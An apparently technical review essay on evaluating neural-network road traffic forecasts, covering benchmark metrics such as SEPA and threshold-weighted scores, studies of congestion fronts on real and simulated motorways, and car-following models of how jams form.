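Graph networks do beat linear models on traffic data, by 15 to 35 percent in Martin and colleagues' tests, a wider gap than on most of the other datasets they tried. But adding just the time of day as an input cuts the linear model's error on PEMS08 by a fifth, and STID, a plain feed-forward network from 2022, nearly closes the rest of the gap without any graph. STID learns a set of numbers for each sensor, time of day and day of the week, and on PEMS-BAY it even beats DCRNN.

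In *Deep Learning for Road Traffic Forecasting* (2020), Manibardo, Laña and Del Ser benchmarked forecasting methods and found that deep learning was not the best in every case.

A graph network can have a small average advantage and still be much better in jams. On METR-LA, DCRNN's average error is 0.72 mph lower than that of the linear model with the time of day. The gain could be similarly small in all traffic. But if the two models were equally good in free flow, DCRNN's error would have to be 4.8 mph lower on average in the 15 percent of readings that are congested. An operator would certainly notice that, but the overall difference in average error is the same in both cases.

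Martin and colleagues also measured how strongly each sensor's readings correlate with its own past and with its neighbours' past. The sensor's own past dominated in every dataset. After they allowed for it, the neighbours' past added relatively little information over long lags. However, these are linear correlations over all hours, so a wave that arrives from downstream on a few mornings a week would barely affect them.

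The way researchers compute the average error can matter more than the model. In *A Comparative Study of Graph Neural Network Speed Prediction during Periods of Congestion* (2022), Oosthuizen, Hoffman and Davel retrained several published networks, including STNN. STNN's published error on METR-LA for forecasts an hour ahead was 3.01 mph, against 3.53 mph for Graph WaveNet. But STNN's developers had used a different test period and had averaged over all horizons up to an hour, including the easy early ones. When Oosthuizen and colleagues scored both models on the same period and at exactly 60 minutes, Graph WaveNet's error was 3.49 mph and STNN's was 3.96 mph, the worst of the three models they compared.

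### Attention against a plain average

Attention lets a model change how much weight it gives each sensor from moment to moment, which should help when a jam is approaching. *Do We Really Need Adaptive Global Spatial Attention for Traffic Forecasting?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this improves forecasts by changing only the part of a model that mixes information across places. In one version, every sensor received the same plain average over all sensors, while in another, attention set the weights.

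Replacing the plain average with attention changed the mean absolute error by between −1.58 and +1.26 percent across six datasets. Both extremes come from taxi data on city grids. On the four road-sensor datasets, the changes ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 percent. On PEMS07, the largest network, attention made each pass through the training data take almost three times as long.

On PEMS03, a version with no mixing had an error of 14.79 vehicles per five minutes. Averaging over sensors up to five hops upstream and downstream reduced the error to 14.52, averaging over the whole network reduced it to 14.26, and attention reduced it to 14.39. On PEMS08, all four versions had errors between 13.33 and 13.38.

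This result is odd because a queue ends at one place, and a network-wide average can show that the morning is unusually busy but not which stretch of road is slow. If averaging across the network works as well as attention, the benchmark's average error probably depends much more on the general level of traffic than on where a particular jam is. When Zhang and colleagues removed the time of day and the other extra inputs and left only flow, attention had an advantage on all six datasets. Apparently, attention had been contributing some information that the time of day and a label for each sensor can provide with less computation.

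All these datasets record flow or taxi movements, so the test can't show whether attention helps forecast a speed drop. Attention could improve forecasts for a few minutes of the day without noticeably changing the average error.

### Scoring only the sudden changes

Kralj, Giaretta and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Graph Pruning with Sudden-Events Evaluation for Traffic Prediction*, looked at those few minutes directly. They introduced a measure called sudden event prediction accuracy, or SEPA. If X(t) is the observed speed at a sensor, a sudden event occurs at time t when, for some earlier time k among the last twelve readings,

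X(t) ≤ X(k) − 20 mph or X(t) ≥ X(k) + 20 mph

The forecast for that moment counts as correct if it is within 10 mph of X(t). After each event, the sensor can't register another for six readings (half an hour). SEPA is the share of events with a correct forecast.

Events of this kind are rare. They made up about 0.3 percent of the PEMS-BAY readings that Kralj and colleagues used for validation (8,188 of 2.5 million) and about 0.6 percent of the readings in PeMSD7-M, a smaller Californian speed dataset.

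They built two artificial forecasts from the true speeds to show how this affects the standard measures. The first matched the true speeds exactly except at sudden events, where it was always wrong by more than the tolerance. Its mean absolute error (MAE) was 0.09 mph and its RMSE 0.99 mph, both lower than real models achieve, but its SEPA was zero. The second had a small random error everywhere but predicted every sudden event within the tolerance. Its MAE was 1.53 mph, its RMSE 1.77 mph and its SEPA 100 percent.

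The demonstration is convincing for MAE but weaker for RMSE. The published averages imply that the blind forecast missed by only about 11 mph, at roughly 0.8 percent of readings. A forecast that kept predicting the old speed through a sudden slowdown would be off by at least 20 mph. With misses of 30 mph at the same readings, MAE would still be only 0.25 mph, but RMSE would reach about 2.7 mph, and the blind forecast would rank last on that measure. RMSE can therefore reveal missed jams if the misses are large enough, so a paper that reports only MAE leaves out a useful warning.

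Kralj and colleagues then tested STGCN, a neural network from 2017. They divided the PEMS-BAY sensors among seven local computers. Each computer trained the model on its own area as new data arrived, and a central server combined the results. They tested this setup with and without giving each computer readings from sensors just across its boundary.

| Horizon | MAE with exchange (mph) | MAE without (mph) | SEPA with exchange (%) | SEPA without (%) |
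|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 1.53 | 1.52 | 56.6 | 56.0 |
| 30 min | 2.03 | 2.04 | 46.5 | 43.9 |
| 60 min | 2.70 | 2.78 | 34.0 | 29.1 |

When forecasting an hour ahead, the network missed two out of three sudden changes, although its mean absolute error was under 3 mph. At 15 minutes it still missed more than four in ten. The rates were similar on the PeMSD7-M dataset, where the share of sudden changes it predicted (SEPA) fell from 55.5 percent at 15 minutes to 30.8 percent at 60 minutes.

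Removing the exchange between areas hardly changed MAE, even for forecasts an hour ahead, but the network then caught about a seventh fewer events at that horizon. A separate comparison, with all the data in one place, removed every link between sensors. On PEMS-BAY, the errors with and without links differed by an average of 0.32 mph in ordinary traffic and 2.44 mph at sudden changes, where the linked network did better. This helps explain the flat results of the attention test, because neighbouring sensors are most useful at moments that make up a fraction of a percent of the score.

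STGCN is an old model, and newer ones may catch more. SEPA also counts a speed change as sudden if it reaches 20 mph within an hour, so an ordinary slide into the rush hour can qualify. It can also count a single jam twice. If traffic slows abruptly at 8:00 and stays slow, the free-flowing readings from just before 8:00 are still inside the hour-long window at 8:35, after the half-hour pause has ended. A forecast made at 8:20 of slow traffic at 8:35 then counts as a success, even though the jam has already formed.

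Lee and colleagues ran a broader test of the same kind in 2021. They computed the standard deviation of speed in a moving 30-minute window and kept the quarter of intervals with the most variation. On METR-LA, the mean absolute errors of eight neural networks were 67 to 180 percent higher in these intervals than over the whole test. Graph WaveNet and an attention model called GMAN still had the lowest errors.

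ASTGCN had the smallest percentage increase in error, and Lee and colleagues considered it more robust for that reason. That conclusion is doubtful because ASTGCN had some of the largest errors to begin with. If one model's error rises from 4 to 7 mph and another's rises from 3 to 6 mph, the first has the smaller percentage increase (75 percent versus 100 percent), but the second is still more accurate in difficult traffic.

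### A wave forecast slightly late scores worse than no wave

SEPA, like MAE and RMSE, measures whether a forecast has the right speed at the right moment. A forecast that predicts a stop-and-go wave at slightly the wrong time is therefore penalized twice, once for missing the wave when it occurred and once for predicting it when it didn't. Weather forecasters call this the double penalty.

Suppose that over ten intervals, traffic moves at 20 km/h for two of them, while a wave passes, and at 60 km/h for the other eight. A forecast of 60 km/h throughout is wrong by 40 km/h in two intervals, so its MAE is 8 km/h. A second forecast gets the wave's depth and length exactly right but places it two intervals late. It is wrong by 40 km/h in the two intervals when the wave passes and in the two when it wrongly predicts one, so its MAE is 16 km/h.

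| Forecast | MAE (km/h) | RMSE (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h throughout | 8.0 | 17.9 |
| 52 km/h throughout, the mean speed | 12.8 | 16.0 |
| Correct wave, one interval late | 8.0 | 17.9 |
| Correct wave, two intervals late | 16.0 | 25.3 |

Forecasting the wave even one interval late removes the whole advantage of forecasting it. The flat forecasts score best, with the median ahead on MAE and the mean ahead on RMSE, because the median minimizes absolute error and the mean minimizes squared error, as with training losses. But a driver or an operator would learn far more from the late wave forecast than from a constant forecast of 52 km/h.

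A forecast that has the wave speed wrong by 1 mph misplaces the wave by half a mile after 30 minutes. For a wave moving at 12 mph, that is a timing error of two and a half minutes, which is enough for the full double penalty when readings are one-minute and waves last two minutes. Five-minute averages reduce the penalty, but only because they have already blurred the waves.

A fairer comparison would match each forecast wave with the nearest observed one and report the errors in timing, depth and length separately. The late forecast above would have a timing error of two intervals and no error in depth or length. The comparison also has to count unmatched waves, both forecast and observed, or a model could score well by forecasting waves all the time.

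### Errors sorted by speed

The most direct way to measure forecast accuracy in slow traffic is to sort the errors by the speed that the sensors later recorded. Oosthuizen and colleagues did this for Graph WaveNet, STNN and a third network, STAWnet, on both METR-LA and PEMS-BAY. Errors grew as traffic slowed, whether sorted by the speed at each sensor or by the average speed across all sensors.

Large errors in very slow traffic must be overestimates, because no sensible forecast is below zero. If traffic is moving at 15 mph, a forecast can be at most 15 mph too low, so an error of 20 mph means the model predicted 35 mph.

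The three models performed almost equally in free flow and differed much more in congestion. Anyone choosing between them by overall error would therefore have relied mostly on results from free flow, where the choice made little difference.

CityUHK (Dongguan)'s *CASAformer* (2025) is a network designed for low speeds, where earlier models perform poorly. Its attention mechanism gives more weight to the sensors that matter most for congestion, and its training loss compensates for having few readings from congested traffic. The university reports that the network clearly outperforms earlier models, especially at speeds below 40 mph.

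Giving extra weight to slow traffic generally makes forecasts less accurate at high speeds. Take again a road where a jam means 20 km/h and free flow 90 km/h. With equal weights, the forecast switches to 20 km/h when the probability of a jam passes one half. Tripling the weight on absolute errors in jams lowers that threshold to one quarter. At a probability of 30 percent, the forecast will then be 20 km/h, which is wrong by 70 km/h in seven cases out of ten, and the expected unweighted error rises from 21 to 49 km/h. An operator who prefers false alarms to missed jams may accept that, but a table of errors in slow traffic alone would show the improvement in jams and leave out the larger errors in free flow.

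### The forecaster's dilemma

That last problem affects every test that selects its cases by what happened afterwards, including speed bands, SEPA and the variable intervals of Lee and colleagues. These tests make even a perfect forecaster look bad.

Suppose that, given everything measurable at 7:30, a road has a 10 percent chance of a jam at 8:00. An ideal forecaster gives a probability of 10 percent, or a speed of 90 km/h if only one number is allowed. On mornings when the jam forms, that speed is wrong by 70 km/h, while a forecaster who predicts a jam every day has no error. If forecasters are graded only on those mornings, the ideal forecaster can improve its grade only by exaggerating the risk of a jam. Lerch and colleagues named this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

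SEPA is harder to exploit in this way because half of its definition concerns recoveries, which a forecast of permanent congestion would miss. But it doesn't count false alarms either, so a model could forecast several sudden slowdowns that never happen without changing its SEPA.

Large errors in the slowest traffic do not prove that the models are bad, because some of them could come from jams that nobody could have foreseen an hour earlier. The errors do show how badly wrong the forecasts are for people stuck in a jam, but they can't be used to rank models or to show how much room there is for improvement.

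One remedy is to group the cases by what was known when the model made its forecast. Oosthuizen and colleagues did this alongside their speed bands. They calculated the average speed for each time of day from past data and chose a fixed daily window, from an hour before that average drops below a threshold until an hour before it finally rises above it again. The window includes days when the jam was mild or never formed, so the errors include those from false alarms. To test how well a model follows an existing queue, an analyst could select all moments when a sensor a few kilometres downstream already reads less than 40 km/h. To test its forecasts of new queues, the analyst could select all moments when flow is close to the highest the road usually carries.

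The other remedy keeps all the cases but changes the score, so that only differences at low speeds count. For a forecast that gives a full distribution, let F(z) be the forecast probability that speed will be at or below z, and let y be the speed that occurs. A threshold-weighted score for speeds up to 50 km/h is

S = ∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz, for z from 0 to 50

where 1(y ≤ z) equals 1 if the speed turned out to be at or below z and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 km/h when traffic runs at 95 costs nothing here, since both are above 50.

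On the road above, where jams mean 20 km/h and free flow means 90, a forecast probability p gives a score of 30 × (1 − p)² if the jam forms and 30 × p² if it does not. With a true probability of 10 percent, three forecasters would score as follows:

| Forecast probability of a jam | Average score, jams only | Average score, all mornings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 24.3 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 27.0 |

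Over all mornings, the honest forecaster scores best and the alarmist scores worst by a wide margin. When only jams are graded, the alarmist scores better than the honest forecaster.

The same idea works for models that output a single speed if the analyst replaces every forecast and observation above 50 km/h with 50, then takes the absolute error. On this road, a forecast of 90 scores 3.0 on average and a forecast of 20 scores 27.0, the same scores as the forecasters who are always certain. A single speed has no equivalent of the 10 percent forecast, so a model can't improve its score in this version by recognising a moderate risk.

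A simpler option is to reduce each forecast to "congested" or "not congested". Theodoropoulos and colleagues did so for horizons of 10 to 60 minutes, on PEMS-BAY and on Dutch motorway data. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of alarms that were right, P, and the share of congested readings that had an alarm, R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If at most 15 percent of the data is congested, a model that never predicts congestion would be right at least 85 percent of the time, but its F1 score would be zero. A model that predicts congestion too often would also score poorly, because false alarms lower its precision.

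The best method in Theodoropoulos and colleagues' comparison was XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees and needs inputs designed by hand, such as earlier speeds at selected sensors. It beat a graph network and an LSTM, even though the neural networks' alarm thresholds were chosen on the test data, which should have made the networks look better than they were. The networks tested were fairly basic, so the result may not hold for the strongest current ones, but it shows that a complicated spatial model is not automatically better at predicting the one thing an operator wants to know.

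A forecast can still get a high F1 almost entirely from jams that have already begun. A persistence forecast, for example, can never predict the start of a jam. If a jam lasts two hours, or 24 five-minute readings, a persistence forecast ten minutes ahead misses the first two congested readings, gets the next 22 right and raises two false alarms after the jam has cleared. Its precision and recall are both 22/24, which gives an F1 of 0.92.

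## Can the models follow a congestion front that already exists?

Following an existing front is easier than forecasting a new jam, because detectors further down the road have already recorded the front and it usually moves at a fairly steady speed. But following the front requires data from a long stretch of road.

### How far the sensors have to reach

A jam front that moves upstream at 15 km/h and will reach a given point in 20 minutes is now 5 km downstream of that point. The vehicles that will meet it there, driving at 90 km/h, are now 30 km upstream. Both distances grow in proportion to the prediction horizon.

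| Prediction horizon | Distance downstream to the arriving jam | Distance upstream to the arriving vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 1.25 km | 7.5 km |
| 10 min | 2.5 km | 15 km |
| 20 min | 5 km | 30 km |
| 40 min | 10 km | 60 km |
| 60 min | 15 km | 90 km |

If the farthest detector is 2 km downstream of the forecast location, a jam passes it only 8 minutes before reaching that location. A forecast made more than 8 minutes ahead will miss an isolated wave.

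If the detectors don't reach far enough upstream, the data include the jam but not the traffic that will determine how fast it grows. Suppose a queue grows at 15 km/h while 1,800 vehicles an hour arrive in each lane, and the detectors end 5 km behind it. Just beyond the last detector, the flow has dropped to 1,500 vehicles an hour per lane. This lighter traffic reaches the queue in about 3 minutes, and the queue then grows at only 7 km/h. A 20-minute forecast that assumes the queue keeps growing at 15 km/h will put its end 2.3 km too far upstream.

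Downstream detectors matter most for following a single stop-and-go wave, because demand hardly affects how fast the wave travels. Upstream detectors matter just as much as downstream ones when the model has to follow the end of a long queue.

### Forty minutes ahead on Interstate 55

*Deep Learning for Short-Term Traffic Flow Prediction* (Polson and Sokolov, 2017) forecast the speed at one detector near Chicago 40 minutes ahead. It used data from 21 loop detectors along 13 miles (21 km) of Interstate 55, in the direction of the city centre, with 90 days from 2013 for training and another 90 for testing. The target detector was near the middle of this stretch. The road downstream of it, about 11 km, was just long enough for a jam moving upstream to be recorded 40 minutes before it reached the detector. The 10 km upstream held only the traffic that would arrive in the next six or seven minutes.

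Their network starts with a linear model that gives unhelpful readings a weight of zero, then passes the remaining readings through several nonlinear layers. In the linear model for this detector, the detector's own latest reading had the largest weight, and the reading before that had a negative weight. The forecast therefore depended on both the speed and whether it was rising or falling.

The best network explained 85 percent of the variance in speed on the test days, and the best linear model explained 83 percent. Errors were largest when traffic changed state, which on a normal day happened around 6 a.m., as congestion began, and around 10 a.m., just before it cleared.

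Polson and Sokolov examined three days more closely. On an ordinary Monday, both models forecast the morning rush hour well. The linear model got the evening congestion wrong, while the network correctly forecast when it would start but not when traffic would recover. On 10 October, a Chicago Bears football game that began at 7 p.m. caused unusual congestion from about 4 p.m., and the network handled it better than the linear model. On 11 December, a day of light snow, all the forecasts lagged behind the measured speeds. Polson and Sokolov attribute the lag to snow slowing traffic in several places at once, whereas a jam normally spreads from one bottleneck.

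Polson and Sokolov also conclude that the network captured shock waves, or moving fronts, in both directions. A front moves backward while a queue grows and forward while it shrinks from behind. Their evidence is a time-space diagram of measured speeds in which they replaced one detector's column with the network's forecasts. This is weak support, because the other 20 columns are measurements and would show the fronts in the right place whatever the network predicted. The diagram can show that the network timed the changes at one location about right, but not that it can predict how a front moves along a road.

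These are also the congestion fronts of whole rush hours. The best network used data in which a filter had replaced each five-minute reading with the median of eight. Such a filter removes almost any slowdown shorter than about 20 minutes, including most stop-and-go waves. When Polson and Sokolov trained a network on unfiltered data, it did worse than a forecast of no change.

### Do the learned weights point downstream?

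If a network follows fronts, it should rely on downstream detectors more in congestion than in free flow. Li, Knoop and van Lint (2021), in *Multistep traffic forecasting by dynamic graph convolution*, built a network that allowed them to check this. They used real detector data from 2018 for both directions of the Rotterdam ring road and for the motorways around Amsterdam, from 2 p.m. to 7 p.m. on weekdays. They kept five of the 27 heavily congested weeks for testing.

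They divided the Rotterdam ring into links of 200 metres. At each time step, the network forecasts a link's next speed mainly from a weighted average of the current speeds nearby:

Σ w(d, t) × v(d, t), summed over d = −k, …, k

Here d is the distance in links from the link in question, positive downstream, and k is the maximum distance. The weights add up to 1, and the network recomputes them at every step from recent traffic.

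Graph attention also recomputes its weights, but its standard form scores each pair of links only by their readings. A congested link therefore gets the same weight whether it is ahead of or behind the link being forecast, although only a jam ahead can spread back to that link. Dynamic graph convolution has separate coefficients for each neighbour's position, so it can weight links ahead and behind differently.

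To summarise where the weights lie, Li and colleagues computed

f = (1/k) Σ d × w(d, t)

The value of f is 1 if all the weight is on the farthest downstream link, −1 if it is all on the farthest upstream link, and 0 if it is spread evenly. In free-flowing traffic, the weights were spread fairly evenly around the link itself. Below about 70 km/h, f rose as traffic slowed because the network put more weight on links far downstream, which it had not been programmed to do.

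At some ramps, however, f stayed near zero even in very slow traffic, because jams there regularly stopped spreading. One was an off-ramp that was not in the data, so the network must have learned its effect from the speeds on the main road.

Li and colleagues trained the network with time steps of 1 to 5 minutes and reaches of 1 to 12 links. For each time step, the error fell quickly as the reach grew, then rose slowly beyond an optimum. The optimum was about the time step multiplied by 19.8 km/h, which is close to the speed of the fastest waves on that road. With two-minute steps, this comes to 660 metres, or four links after rounding up.

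They also compared ten-minute forecasts for one afternoon. With a reach of only two links, this average can carry information 400 metres in each two-minute step, which is 12 km/h. The forecast waves moved at about 13 km/h and the real ones at about 18, so the forecast waves were 0.8 km out of place after ten minutes. With four links, the waves were sharp and in the right place, and the forecast showed two areas of congestion merging. With eight links, the edges blurred because each average covered more than one wave.

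This is the best evidence here that a network can learn how jams move, but part of the pattern may come from the data preparation. Li and colleagues filled gaps between measurements with the adaptive smoothing method, which assumes a fixed wave speed in congested traffic. If detectors stand 500 metres apart, many of the 200-metre links have no detector, and their speeds are estimated using that assumption. A network trained on these estimates could partly be relearning the wave speed that the smoothing assumed. Scoring forecasts only against raw detector readings would settle this.

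Even so, Li and colleagues consider their model unsuitable for predicting the onset of congestion. They limit its forecasts to 30 minutes or less in busy peak hours because each step builds on the last, so a new bottleneck quickly makes the forecast inaccurate.

### Three simulated motorways

In a master's thesis at Delft, *Short-Term Traffic Forecasting on Highways Using Neural Networks*, Simons (2021) sorted forecasts by the kind of congestion. Simons used the program AIMSUN to simulate individual vehicles on three motorways, with virtual detectors every 100 metres and readings every two minutes. The networks were recurrent, with gated units like those in DCRNN but no graph, and forecast speeds 20 minutes ahead from the previous 30 minutes of readings.

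- The short road had 1.5 km of detectors upstream of a point where three lanes become two.
- The ramp road was 10.7 km long, with several on-ramps and off-ramps. Depending on demand, it produced stop-and-go waves, a broad area of slow traffic or almost no congestion.
- The long road had 10 km of detectors and a single lane drop, with a queue whose upstream end moved at different speeds in different scenarios.

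Simons compared the networks with a forecast of no change, which is persistence.

| Road | Network MAE (km/h) | No-change MAE (km/h) | Network RMSE (km/h) | No-change RMSE (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short road | 7.61 | 7.26 | 16.12 | 16.33 |
| Ramp road | 4.73 | 8.98 | 8.09 | 15.71 |
| Long road | 2.85 | 10.28 | 8.68 | 25.27 |

On the short road, the forecasts looked like the latest measurements shifted 20 minutes later. This happened because congestion filled the whole 1.5 km within 20 to 30 minutes. By the time any detector recorded a slowdown, nearly the whole road was due to be congested at the forecast time, and until then the data contained no front. Simons tried other training settings and far larger networks, but neither helped.

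On the long road, the networks followed the end of the queue well, at several speeds. Simons calls this congestion a moving synchronised pattern, meaning a region of slow-moving traffic that travels upstream, but its downstream end stayed at the lane drop, so it was closer to an ordinary bottleneck queue. Forecasts 30 minutes ahead were still fairly accurate, with a mean absolute error of 3.36 km/h.

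Simons set the demand so that these fronts moved at 5 km/h or less, at most a third of the speed of a typical stop-and-go wave. Such a front covers at most 1.7 km in 20 minutes. The ramp road had a faster front, which moved about 6 km in half an hour (about 12 km/h), and the 20-minute forecasts did not clearly reproduce its movement. The thesis is therefore good evidence that a network can follow a slow queue, but weaker evidence that it can follow fronts at the speeds common on real roads.

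Stop-and-go waves were even harder to forecast. Four minutes ahead, the forecasts showed them clearly and moving at about the right speed. At 10 minutes the waves were blurred, and at 20 minutes the individual waves were gone. The mean absolute error barely reflected this loss, rising only from 3.2 km/h at 4 minutes to 4.0 km/h at 10 minutes and 4.7 km/h at 20 minutes.

One reason is that waves in this simulation dissolved after about 20 minutes. Most of the waves present at the time being forecast had not yet formed when the network made its forecast, so it had to predict their onset. Real waves can last much longer. Some in Florida travelled 50 km, which takes more than three hours at 15 km/h, so a network might be able to follow real waves further ahead than Simons's results suggest.

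### Where and when the errors peak

Simons also averaged the errors at each detector and time of day over many simulated days to produce a time-space diagram of error. On the long road, the errors traced the outline of the queue. They were largest at the lane drop around 3:50 p.m., when congestion began, and at the upstream end of the queue around 5:50 and 6:20 p.m., when the queue started to shrink.

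At that point the end of the queue was 4 to 8 km from the lane drop, on a road with 10 km of detectors. In the worst case, the detectors covered only 2 km of road behind the queue, little more than a minute of driving. The drop in demand that would shrink the queue was therefore not yet in the data when the network made its 20-minute forecast. Simons also found large errors when the end of the queue stayed in roughly the same place, because its exact position kept fluctuating.

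Errors did not rise towards the two ends of the measured road, although Simons had expected them to. This is unsurprising on the long road, where traffic in the last kilometre upstream always flowed freely and was easy to forecast.

On the long road, adding flow to the inputs cut the mean absolute error from 3.64 to 2.85 km/h, and the network forecast the start of congestion fairly accurately. With speeds alone, it got the start wrong and forecast that the queue would extend too far upstream. On the ramp road, adding flow raised the error from 4.73 to 5.06 km/h. According to Simons, this happened because this type of network has to forecast every quantity it receives, and the flows on that road were complicated.

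The choice of loss affected how sharp the forecast front was. On the short road, a network trained on squared error never forecast less than 40 km/h, although actual speeds fell below 20 km/h. On the long road, Simons trained a simpler network that forecast only the final step. Its forecasts changed gradually between free and congested traffic when it was trained on squared error, and abruptly when it was trained on absolute error. This is consistent with squared error favoring the mean of the possible speeds, which blurs a front whose position is uncertain, and absolute error favoring the median, which can still change abruptly.

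### What the simulation leaves out

Repetition in the data may explain much of the apparent success in predicting onset on the long road. Simons ran each demand scenario 100 times with small random differences, then mixed the runs before dividing them into training, validation and test sets. Every test day therefore had close copies among the training days, and demand rose at the same clock time in all of them. Forecasts made 30 minutes ahead showed nearly the same small patch of congestion between 3:40 and 4:10 p.m. in every scenario. Simons takes this as a sign that the network had memorised the schedule.

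Giving the network 50 minutes of past data instead of 30 also reduced the error. Simons doubts that traffic from so long ago could still affect a 10 km road, and suspects that the longer inputs made it easier for the network to recognise a scenario.

The simulated traffic was also more regular than real traffic, with no crashes, holidays or bad weather. Speeds inside the long road's queue were nearly uniform, whereas detectors at a similar lane drop on the Dutch A20 recorded fine-scale stop-and-go waves within the slow traffic. The simulated demand changed abruptly, which may have made the turning points harder to predict than real ones. In most other respects the simulated traffic was easier to predict, and Simons expects lower accuracy on real roads.

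Newer measurements on real roads are consistent with this. The network that Kralj and colleagues tested in 2025 missed many sudden speed changes. But it was an old model, and their measure counts new jams together with fronts arriving from downstream, so the result doesn't establish how well current networks follow a front.

### Shifting the front without a network

None of these three studies compares its network with the obvious simple method, which is to measure the front's speed and move the front along at that speed. For a moving jam, the forecast is

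forecast(x, t + h) = v(x − w × h, t)

where x is the position in the driving direction and w is the speed of the jam, negative when it moves upstream. If w is −15 km/h and h is 20 minutes, the forecast for a place is the speed now measured 5 km downstream. Persistence is the special case in which w is zero. For a queue at a bottleneck, only the upstream end should move, which is where the smoothing method of Treiber and colleagues went wrong as a forecast.

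If a network beats a forecast of no change, that is weak evidence that it would also beat a forecast that simply shifts the existing front along the road at its estimated speed. Suppose the end of a queue on a 10 km road moves at 5 km/h, with traffic at 105 km/h outside the queue and 25 km/h inside. After 20 minutes, a forecast of no change is wrong by 80 km/h along 1.7 km, which adds 13 km/h to the average error over the road. A shift that has the front's speed wrong by 1 km/h misplaces the end of the queue by only 330 metres and adds 2.7 km/h. While the front moves steadily, a shift can therefore provide most of the possible improvement over a forecast of no change, without any training.

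Timing errors distort a front's measured speed less over longer distances. A front moving at 15 km/h takes 2 minutes to travel between detectors 500 metres apart, so a 1-minute timing error could give a speed of 10 or 30 km/h. Over 3 km, the same error would give a speed between 14 and 16 km/h. For stop-and-go waves, an operator could use the road's usual wave speed instead of measuring each wave, at least where waves are as regular as those near Nashville.

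A forecast can no longer locate individual waves once its position error reaches half the distance between them. The waves behind the rear-end crash near Nashville were 0.7 km apart, so an error of 2 km/h in wave speed would reach that 0.35 km limit in about 11 minutes, and an error of 1 km/h in 21. These times are not far from the range at which Simons's networks lost the waves, although the simulated waves also failed to last.

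The Rotterdam network comes close to just shifting the speed pattern upstream. With two-minute steps, a weight of 1 on the third link downstream would copy the speed from 600 metres ahead at every step, which would move the whole pattern upstream at 18 km/h. The network can also account for exceptions, such as the off-ramp where jams usually stop.

A fair comparison would therefore score both the network and the shift at every moment when a front is already in the data. It should report separately the cases in which the front is about to meet a ramp or the arriving flow is changing, because a constant shift is likely to fail there and a network has the most room to improve on it.

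## Can the models foresee when and where a jam will begin?

Before a jam forms, detectors still show free-flowing traffic, and there is no jam front whose movement a model can project along the road. The model can only estimate whether a jam has become likely. A jam may be likely because dense traffic has become unstable, because demand is close to capacity, or because of a crash, bad weather or a big event.

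Where a jam will begin is usually easier to forecast than when. Recurring jams form at bottlenecks, as Mikolasek notes in *Stochastic highway capacity* (2025), so a neural network can learn the likely places from past jams. The start time can depend on what a single driver does.

### How drivers turn a small disturbance into a jam

In 2008, the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues in Japan showed that a jam can form without any bottleneck. They put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres around and asked the drivers to keep to a steady 30 km/h. According to *An accident?* (2008), a news release from the Institute of Physics, traffic flowed freely at first, but small changes in speed built up until some cars stopped briefly. Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues (2009) reported in *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* that the jam appeared after roughly ten minutes.

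*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes a later experiment with 21 cars on a 260-metre circle, where a wave was present after 93 seconds, much sooner than in Japan. Each car had about 12 metres of road, compared with 10 in Japan, so higher density can't be why the wave came sooner.

In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) varied the number of cars between 10 and 40 on a circle 314 metres around in a baseball stadium. In the sessions they analysed, traffic flowed freely with up to 25 cars, and jams occurred with 28 or more. That puts the critical density between 80 and 90 cars per kilometre at these low speeds. With 28 to 30 cars, both free and jammed flow occurred at the same density. Of two sessions with 30 cars on the same day, one produced a jam of stopped or nearly stopped cars,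 and the other a mixture of free flow and milder jams.

The drivers' mood also mattered. On the first of the two days, the drivers were so cautious that speeds did not fluctuate more as density rose, even with 40 cars on the track. A detector that measured only density could not have distinguished the two days.

A ring exaggerates the problem in one respect, because a disturbance keeps coming back to the same drivers, whereas on a real road it may reach lighter traffic and die out. Researchers have long disagreed about how often real jams start without a bottleneck. *Traffic experiment reveals the nature of car-following* (2014) describes some engineers who believe that every jam can be traced to a bottleneck if you look hard enough, and some physicists who found that jams can arise spontaneously. If the engineers are right, jams should be easier to forecast, because a bottleneck at least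 determines where they start.

### When a disturbance grows

The optimal velocity model is a simple description of how one car follows another. It assumes that each driver has a preferred speed V(s) for every distance s to the car in front, and adjusts the actual speed v towards it:

dv/dt = a × [V(s) − v]

A driver with a large a adjusts quickly, and 1/a is the adaptation time. Now suppose that all cars are evenly spaced and drive at the same speed, and add a slight ripple to the spacing. Let θ be the shift in the ripple's phase from one car to the next, and let f be the slope of V(s), which is how much the preferred speed rises for each extra metre of distance. For long ripples, where θ is small, the equation gives a growth rate of

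θ² × f × (f/a − ½)

The ripple grows if f is greater than a/2 and fades if it is smaller. *Generalized Optimal Velocity Model for Traffic Flow* derives a threshold that reduces to this one for the original model, without assuming that the ripples are long.

For example, suppose drivers keep a distance between front bumpers of 7.5 metres plus however far they travel in 1.8 seconds. An extra metre then raises the preferred speed by 1/1.8 = 0.56 metres per second, and ripples grow if the adaptation time is longer than 0.9 seconds. On a nearly empty road, extra distance doesn't change anyone's speed, so f is zero and traffic is stable. *On the Controversy around Daganzo's Requiem for and Aw-Rascle's Resurrection* (2008) explains that with realistic speed-distance curves, traffic tends to be unstable at medium densities and stable at low and high ones.

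This condition can show that traffic is ready to jam, but the time of the jam also depends on the size of the first disturbance and how fast it grows. Suppose one driver slows by 1 km/h and each following driver slows by 5 percent more than the one in front. After 50 vehicles the slowdown is

1.05⁵⁰ × 1 km/h ≈ 11 km/h

At 1,800 vehicles an hour, 50 vehicles pass in 100 seconds. By then the slowdown would be 7 km/h if it grew by 4 percent per vehicle, but 18 km/h if it grew by 6 percent.

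Real disturbances do not grow at a constant rate. *A comparison study on the growth pattern of traffic oscillations* (2018) reports the size of speed oscillations car by car along a platoon. In the runs at 25 km/h, the size rose from 0.31 at the first car to 1.00 at the ninth, or about 16 percent per car, and then to 1.63 at the twenty-second, or about 4 percent per car. A rate of 5 percent is therefore reasonable for a whole platoon but too low for its first few cars.

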